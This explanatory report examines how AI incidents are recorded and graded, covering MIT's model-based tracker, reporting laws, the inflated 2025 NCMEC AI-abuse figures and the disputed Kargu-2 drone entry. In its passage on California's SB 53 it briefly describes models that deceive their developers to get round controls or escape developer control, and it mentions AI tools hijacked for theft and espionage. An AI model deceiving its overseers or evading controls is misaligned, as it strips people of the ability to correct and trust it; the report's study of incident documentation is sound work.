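A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a language model over the AI Incident Database's reports to rate the severity of the harm and sort each incident into risk categories. It collects no incidents of its own. Language models make it easy to reclassify the whole collection when the categories change, and the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* also cites this advantage of automation.

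MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested eight models against joint answers that two experts agreed on after independently classifying ten incidents. Agreement between the experts' independent classifications was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human score on all five classification schemes. But they had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do on others. They plan to hold some incidents back for the next test. The comparison may also favor the models, because two experts' joint answer is probably less erratic than either expert's own answer.

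Human reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, so matching it isn't much of an achievement. If two experts who read the same reports can't agree on how bad the harm was, a chart of average severity by year may mostly reflect who did the rating. The reviewers also had to work only from the reports, so the pilot tested whether a model reads a news story as an expert would, not whether the story was true. On its website, MIT calls the trends "indicative" and warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

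The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository draws on similar public reports to the AI Incident Database but uses its own methods. It also includes controversies, which can be about systems that haven't yet harmed anyone. Adding the two totals together would combine different units and count many events twice.

#### Counting what the press covers

All of these collections depend heavily on what becomes public. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories to be overrepresented, and warn against assuming that a country with no entries had no incidents. The bias could be severe for armed conflict, since a drone strike in a place without reporters may leave no public source.

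*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the stories in the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so its findings are explicitly about media attention. The paper also notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Neither trend shows whether AI is causing more or less harm, because the number of people using it has also been changing.

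### Laws that require reports

A law can require reports from the companies that hold the logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and finds that they differ in who must report, what triggers a report, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. The two best-known AI laws with reporting duties also differ on most of these points, and neither was written mainly to document misuse.

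Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure. They must report a serious incident to the national authority once they establish a causal link with the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is in effect a rule on preserving evidence.

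**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
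- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident of certain kinds.

**The OECD's common reporting framework** is a data format that governments can adopt, but it creates no legal duty by itself. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) narrowed 88 possible questions from four existing schemes to 29, of which seven are compulsory.

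| | Article 73 | SB 53 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | A critical safety incident | Any AI incident or hazard |
| Deadline | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
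| Evidence | At least a reasonable likelihood that the AI caused it | The date, why it qualifies and a short description | Supporting material, such as links or files |
| Publicity | Goes to authorities, who must protect confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Up to whoever adopts it |
| Military use | Outside, if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Lawful federal activity is outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Inside |
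| Deliberate misuse | Not excluded, but many of the tools involved aren't high-risk | Inside, at catastrophic scale | Inside |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act as passed set Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A company probably has no duty to report on a high-risk system before the rules that define such systems apply. A missing report can therefore count as evidence that nothing happened only if the duty had begun for that kind of system.

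Some of the cases in earlier sections show how little these laws would have covered. Lavender is a military tool. The espionage campaign that used Claude had no reported deaths and no known loss near $1 billion, so SB 53 almost certainly wouldn't cover it. Misuse alone doesn't make Claude a high-risk system under Article 73, although Article 55 of the EU Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Binance theft of October 2026, at roughly $6.3 billion, was large enough to meet California's loss threshold. But a theft counts only if one of the largest models materially contributed and acted without meaningful human oversight, and the thieves were arguably overseeing the hijacked tool by steering it.

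The OECD framework would accept all three cases, but its form also has gaps. It requires a title, a description, the AI's connection to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional, so a report could be complete without any of them.

The compulsory question about the AI's connection has "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single answer. That puts a doctor who trusted an AI diagnosis too much in the same category as a fraudster who used a voice clone. A later question about wrongful use is optional, and there is no question about how sure the submitter is.

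#### Why companies and governments hold back

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies are best placed to record AI incidents but have a strong legal reason not to. A plaintiff who sues over a product has to show harm, and the plaintiff's lawyers would want an honest internal account of what went wrong. Governments can collect security data, which companies see as protecting them, more easily than data that could increase a powerful company's liability.

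His argument may also explain why AI companies voluntarily publish threat reports about hackers but much less about people their own products have hurt. In the first case the company is catching an attacker, while in the second it may be sued for the harm. If so, the public record will overstate the share of AI harm that comes from malicious outsiders.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might well make products safer, but an outsider trying to document a case would gain almost nothing from it.

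As of June 2026, McGregor judged that the EU and Californian reporting duties covered only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that the infrastructure for collecting and sharing the data at scale didn't exist. A US bill introduced that month, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "misuse" and "safety incident" and is meant to lead to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

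### The 2025 surge in reports to NCMEC

US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. The reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

In July 2025 The New York Times published the half-year figure of 485,000 reports under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and nobody publicly explained what those reports were for six months.

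In January 2026, Bloomberg reporters found out that Amazon had been scanning data it had gathered to train AI models, according to their story in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Software compared the files with a database of known abuse images of real children. Amazon removed the matches before training and reported them. It said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

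Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports in the "flood" weren't about AI-generated images. Amazon was trying to keep abuse images out of its models, but the public took its reports as evidence that AI was producing such images.

Many of Amazon's matches may not have been abuse images either. The company said it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which gave "a high percentage of false positives". Scanners often use hashes that, unlike those that protect evidence, give similar codes to similar pictures, so a cropped or resized copy still matches. A looser threshold also matches more innocent pictures.

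#### What was in the total

NCMEC's full-year count came to more than 1.5 million. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks it down:

| Reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information that anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| AI connection indicated, but its role unclear | More than 133,000 |
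| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded image and a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

The row that best fits the 2025 headline covers people who made or possessed AI-generated material, and it accounts for less than half a percent of the total. Clear misuse also includes trying to generate such images and using AI to alter them. Together with the last row, these account for about 185,000 reports, or 12% of the total.

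The non-Amazon categories add up to about 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's share from the total leaves roughly 400,000. Rounding might account for part of the difference, but NCMEC doesn't explain it. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) uses the higher figure and rightly warns that it counts tips rather than victims or images.

#### The correction went too far as well

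After Bloomberg's story, Pfefferkorn wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were "very low-volume". She had reason to think so, because Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC published a breakdown that included about 400,000 AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, but there were more than 12,000 of those, which is still a large number.

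The increase remains when Amazon's reports are excluded. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them carried the AI label, AI-related reports from everyone else rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to about 400,000. Some of that rise could come from companies ticking the AI box more often. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC similarly rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025 because a new law expanded the duty to report.

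Companies ticked the "Generative AI" box on hundreds of thousands of reports that contained no AI-generated images, and they also failed to flag most of the files that NCMEC's staff thought AI had made. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. Staff can misjudge a picture too, but they were looking at the file and answering one question about it.

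The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, publishes a narrower count. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Those numbers rise if analysts search harder or more people send in tips, so they can't measure how much material exists. But each one counts images that the IWF classified as AI-made, which is what most readers of the 2025 headline thought its figure counted.

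#### Who should have caught it

The AI Incident Database's rules would have excluded all of Amazon's reports, because AI was only the intended destination of the data. NCMEC had a single box for every possible connection with AI. When Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed NCMEC staff in February 2025, the staff already knew that companies used the box to mean different things. Amazon could have explained its reports in a couple of sentences when it started sending them.

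A legal duty to report didn't help much here because it didn't require Amazon to include the details that would have made its reports useful. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash value, and that it had learned of the false positives only about a week before she wrote. Amazon said it didn't have the information needed for an actionable report because of how it sourced the data. Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and holds a seat on its board, so the two could easily have discussed the problem.

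NCMEC says it is modernising the form over several years, and that even a better form will still depend on what companies choose to enter. That is true, but adding a separate box for "found in training data" would have been a small change. Amazon was sending over 2,000 reports a day, so with that box the first day's figures would have shown where the reports came from.

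## Building one incident record from mixed evidence

Some of the best improvements to AI incident records would require little more than adding a box to NCMEC's form. Others would require investigators, lawyers and secure storage, which incident databases mostly lack.

The table compares the practices of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, open-source investigators who follow OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol, and the AI Incident Database, whose editors use the guide by Atherton and McGregor.

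| | Sanctions panel | Open-source investigation | Incident database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming sources | Names them unless that would put someone at unacceptable risk | Records who posted an item and where; accepts anonymous uploads | Links to public reports and gives their authors |
| Independence | Wants several independent sources, and images from at least two unrelated ones | Warns that many posts may share one origin | Accepts one adequate source |
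| Preservation | Keeps sensitive evidence in secure UN archives | Keeps an untouched original, a hash and at least three copies | Keeps the full text of each report |
| Confidence wording | "Reasonable grounds to believe" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Depends on the court or inquiry that uses the material | "Allegedly", "reportedly", "purportedly" |
| Right of reply | Normal before publication, with exceptions | Outside the protocol's six steps | Outside the editors' workflow, though entries can carry later responses |
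| Corrections | Issues separate corrections and should publish late rebuttals | Keeps the original so that others can redo the work | Editors should correct openly, but dated notes are optional |
| Publishing evidence | Puts evidence in annexes and offers more to the Security Council | Removes details that could endanger people, even if they are already public | Links to sources that anyone can read |

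The Berkeley Protocol is the easiest to borrow from because most of its rules are about looking after files, which a database already does. The panel's rules are often written for inquiries in which the UN asks the questions.

### Four cheap changes

The most useful change would be to trace every report to its original source. For each claim element, editors would note who first made the claim and whether later reports got it from a different source. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) deals with a related problem. It pools records from three incident databases and uses a language model to decide which ones describe the same event. The model is instructed to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge "erases an incident". Editors who can't tell whether two articles had separate informants should instead count them as one source, because wrongly counting them as two would create false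 corroboration.

The AI Incident Database already links each report to a copy at the Internet Archive, and its guide forbids editors to change a source's text without saying so. A hash of the original page, published outside the database, would also let readers check that nobody had done this. The hash has to come from the original page because the cleaned-up text that editors store will never match that page's hash.

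Editors could also replace the single "reportedly" in a title with a confidence level for each element of the claim, and keep a dated log of corrections. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, has good rules for such a log. Its editors correct a record in place and state where the correction came from. They never reuse a record number, and if they merge two records, the old number becomes an alias. The log should automatically record the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason.

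If all this took an extra half-hour per incident, the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 would have required 74 extra hours, or under six hours a week. Going back over the whole archive would take about 800 hours, and the most cited entries would be a sensible place to start.

### How to grade a claim

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorts every important claim into one of three levels. Level A is primary evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable secondary reporting that clearly attributes the claim. Level C is inference, unverified synthesis or wording found only in an AI-generated answer, which can prompt questions but can't establish facts.

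The paper also warns against "source laundering", in which a publisher's name beside a paragraph makes readers think the publisher supports every sentence in it. The warning is about AI-generated answers, but people do this too. Trimble wrote that a footnote in the UN report attributed the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote belongs to the next sentence, which is about jamming. Trimble's readers would have believed that the panel had cited a source for the autonomous attack.

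Like the AI Incident Database's ranking of sources, the three levels mostly reflect closeness to the event, so a manufacturer's denial and the UN finding it denies would both be level A. The paper partly concedes this, noting that participants wrote much of the public record it uses. NATO's intelligence services avoid the problem with a two-part code, in which a letter from A to F rates the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility. An improbable report from a usually reliable source is rated B5.

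That code may be too fine for editors with half an hour. A workable version would borrow the likelihood scale that ODNI gives American intelligence analysts, and add a confidence level with a published rule:

- **High:** at least two independent sources, one of them a record or first-hand account that an outsider has examined.
- **Moderate:** one well-placed source that explains how it knows, or an admission by the accused.
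- **Low:** one source that doesn't explain how it knows, or an inference.

The rule is crude, but two editors applying it to the same claim would have a fair chance of agreeing, which isn't true of "reportedly".

### The Kargu-2 entry

The AI Incident Database's entry on Libya is *Incident 121*, "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". The database dates the incident to 27 March 2020. The title describes the drone as autonomous and its use as remote. According to the summary, forces backed by the Tripoli government allegedly used the drone to track down and attack enemies fleeing rocket attacks.

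Three reports in the database support the entry: NPR's (Report 2105), iAfrikan's (Report 2106) and The New York Times' (Report 2104). A 2024 copy of the site shows four. The missing one is an article by Kallenborn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly", which both NPR and the Times cite. The entry's main page doesn't explain why the article was removed, but a correction log would.

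The loss doesn't weaken the evidence, because all three remaining reports rest on the same UN passage. That passage is the entry's only source on whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone by itself. NPR quotes paragraph 63, about hunting down convoys. The Times also quotes paragraph 64, and iAfrikan quotes from 63, 64 and 65. None of the three found a fighter who was there, a wreck or a video. The Times did ask the UN, which declined to comment, and the drone's maker, STM, which didn't respond. The Times and NPR also quoted specialists who doubted the story, but they were reading the same UN report.

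Tracing the reports also turns up errors in the entry:

- The detail about rocket attacks comes from the Times. The UN panel wrote that rocket launchers and howitzers fired on Haftar's tanks and artillery, and that drones subsequently hunted his convoys and retreating troops. It didn't describe men running from rockets.
- 27 March is the day Libya's prime minister announced an offensive, not the date of any known Kargu-2 attack.
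- The victims may not have been Libyan. The panel wrote that many Sudanese fighters served on Haftar's front lines around Tripoli.
- An automatic classification attached to the entry names AI as the main cause, which is the very point in dispute.

Inconsistent dates can hide duplicates when databases are combined. *Whose Risks Count?* looks for similar records only among those dated within 45 days of each other. It could therefore fail to match a record dated March 2020 with a duplicate dated from the 2021 press coverage, unless the two shared an identifier or a link to the same article.

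The entry may well fail the database's current rules, which require a specific event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the database occasionally gives one title to a cluster of related events, and this entry does something similar by presenting weeks of fighting as one attack on one day. Atherton and McGregor have a separate category, the "issue", for alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected, and strictly the Kargu-2 claim belongs there. Moving the entry would be reasonable if it kept its incident number, but deleting it would be a mistake because people will keep looking up the first killer robot and would find only the headlines.

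A rewritten entry could read:

> **UN Panel Reported Possible Autonomous Use of Kargu-2 Drones in Libya**
>
> A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones attacked convoys and retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar's forces in western Libya in 2020. It listed the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which can steer itself by machine vision, among the weapons that may have been used. It described such weapons as programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but identified no specific autonomous attack. The manufacturer denies autonomous use. Every news report attached here relies on the same UN passage.

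That is within the 500 or so characters that the guide recommends. The date field would hold 8 March 2021, the date of the UN report, with a note that the alleged attacks took place in 2020 on unknown days. The grades would follow underneath:

| Claim element | Statement | Likelihood | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event | Drones attacked Haftar's convoys and retreating troops | Very likely | Moderate | One UN panel, which listed the kinds of source behind the passage |
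| The event | A Kargu-2 took part | Likely | Low | The panel named it only as an example of one of two possible kinds of attacker |
| AI involvement | Government forces had a drone that could recognise targets | Very likely | Moderate | The panel recorded the transfer; STM describes the software |
| What the AI did | A Kargu-2 chose and attacked a target by itself | No estimate | Low | One sentence about a category of weapons, with no source of its own |
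| Who used it | If a Kargu-2 attacked, Libyan government forces or their Turkish backers launched it | Very likely | Moderate | The panel's account of who had such weapons; no unit or operator named |
| What difference it made | The AI changed who was harmed, or how badly | No estimate | Low | No identified victim |

Any number an editor put in the fourth row would mostly reflect what that editor already believed about autonomous drones. Kallenborn, whose article did the most to spread the story, acknowledged in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the weapon had attacked people autonomously.

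The last row is also hard to fill because casualties are difficult to attribute to any one weapon. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies, made this point in the article reprinted by the ICRC, noting that long-range missiles and howitzers were part of the same fighting.

The record should also include STM's response. A reader who relies on the Times article will think the company said nothing. According to The EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone had used autonomous technology to attack and stressed the role of a human operator pressing a button.

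Editors should be equally strict with later material. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) has an AI-written summary describing the drone as capable of lethal strikes without direct human control, but this does not provide a second source for the Libya incident.

### Rules that need staff or legal protection

Database editors working remotely can't visit a strike site or interview a drone crew. Even if a database had the money for fieldwork, it couldn't easily meet the duties that come with confidential interviews. The UN's Libya panel reveals details that could identify a witness only if the witness agrees or the panel is certain there is no danger. Judging the danger takes people who know the country. A court could also order a database to hand over its notes, and a small nonprofit lacks the UN's legal immunities.

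Even a formal right of reply, which only requires a letter, would take considerable work. Between late October 2019 and early February 2020, the Libya panel sent 91 letters to governments and got 55 replies. Writing to one accused party for each of the database's 148 new incidents would have required more letters, from an organisation that governments feel much freer to ignore than the panel. The organisation would also have to read the replies, including some from lawyers.

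A lighter version would still catch a lot. The database could automatically send the named company or agency a link to the entry, publish without waiting for a reply, and attach any reply word for word with its date. Before publication, an editor could spend five minutes looking for an existing denial, which would have turned up Guleryuz's. An automatic notice carries little risk to sources when the entry uses only public material, but editors should skip it if it might draw an armed group's attention to a named witness.

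### What to withhold, and how to admit it

Records of AI misuse contain information that should stay private, for reasons that depend on the evidence. There is still a strong case for openness, because readers can't check what is withheld.

| Material | When to withhold it | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of witnesses and victims | When naming them could bring retaliation, or readers don't need the name | An outside reviewer, if the person agrees |
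| Faces and exact locations in video | When they could lead someone to the people shown | Investigators and courts |
| A government's or panel's secret source | The identity, but seldom the type of evidence | The body that receives the confidential annex |
| Prompts, malicious code and attack methods | While publication would help somebody repeat the harm | Affected companies and security teams |
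| Chat logs | Passages about other people or unrelated private matters | An independent reviewer or a court |
| Detector results | Almost never; the tool, version, score and file quality should be public | Everyone |
| Child abuse images | Always; a database shouldn't hold them | Police and authorised hotlines |

Incident databases are currently slightly inconsistent about names. Atherton and McGregor advise against naming an elderly scam victim whose identity adds nothing, and prefer a class such as "elderly scam victims". But they also want the complete text of each article, which may well contain her name. *The Agent Incident Registry* stores short quotations instead of whole articles, which exposes fewer people but leaves less to check if the original disappears. A better compromise would be to restrict access to the full copy, publish a version with the name redacted, and publish hashes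 of both.

Editors should leave a notice in place of anything they remove. For the invented drone strike, it might read: "Name and rank of one crew member withheld for his safety. An outside reviewer has confirmed that he was on duty that day. Next review in two years." Readers then know what kind of evidence is missing, why, and who has seen it. The review date matters because temporary secrecy tends to become permanent without one.

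Evidence that no outsider has inspected shouldn't raise a claim above low confidence, however strong its owner says it is. This rule would annoy intelligence services and some AI companies, and it would sometimes rate true claims too low, but it would also give those organizations a reason to let outsiders inspect their evidence.

Security teams already use labels to control how information is shared. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an association of incident response teams, red information is for the named recipients only. Amber information may go to people in their organisation and its clients who need it, and a stricter form of amber keeps it inside the organisation. Green information may circulate in the wider community, and clear information has no limit. The labels would suit attack methods and company logs, but they depend on trust. An incident record would also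 have to add a reason for the restriction and an expiry date, because the labels include neither.

Aviation offers a different model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and other staff. NASA can phone the person who reported a problem before it removes names and adds the report to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

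This works because most of the reporters made honest mistakes. Reporters get no protection for crimes, and AI misuse is deliberate by definition, so the person responsible has no reason to file a report. An engineer who noticed the misuse might file one, but once the names are removed, nobody can ask the engineer another question. That is a bigger problem when deciding whether a brigade killed three men than when fixing a runway sign.

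### Would a higher bar erase people?

The main objection to this is that harm is better documented in wealthier places. A fraud victim in London may have a police report, bank records and a newspaper story, while a family hit by a drone in a remote village may have only one relative with a phone. A database that required two independent sources would exclude the family's case.

The imbalance is already large. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 424 incidents from the United States in the AIAAIC repository, 46.9% of the total, with Britain next at 6.5%. Some of that gap reflects where companies deploy AI, but probably not all of it.

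Suppose two countries each have 100 real incidents. In the first, which has plenty of reporters, 50 incidents have two independent sources and 30 have only one. In the second, 5 have two sources and 25 have only one. A two-source rule would record 50 incidents against 5, so the first country would appear to have ten times as many. A one-source rule would record 80 against 30, which is still wrong but much closer to the true ratio.

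Accepting single-source entries lets in more false claims. If 15 invented stories also got in with one source each, about a fifth of the single-source entries would be false. If each entry showed its evidence grade, a researcher could exclude all the single-source entries and see how many cases from each country were lost. A strict rule would keep those cases out of the record, so the researcher would never know they had existed. NASA does something similar with aviation reports, publishing ones that nobody has corroborated and telling readers so.

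*The Agent Incident Registry* keeps leads in quarantine until editors can retrieve a supporting source. That is sensible for failures at software companies, which leave plenty of web pages, but a lead from a village with no news site could stay in quarantine forever. Editors could instead publish such a lead with a low evidence grade and without naming the accused unit, which would limit the harm if the lead were false.

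Even with grades, the people of the village could be left out again at the analysis stage, because many analysts prefer clean data and would filter out everything marked "low". Database maintainers could make this less likely by publishing every count at each grade and including the grade in every download. It would also help to separate weak claims that somebody investigated without finding much from those that nobody has investigated. The village's claim may be weak only because no one went there. Serious claims that nobody has investigated could go on a public list for investigators with travel budgets.

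The grades would need checking. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification, and an audit could include a sample that two editors grade separately. If they often disagreed about what counts as "moderate", the grading rule would need rewriting before anyone charted the grades.
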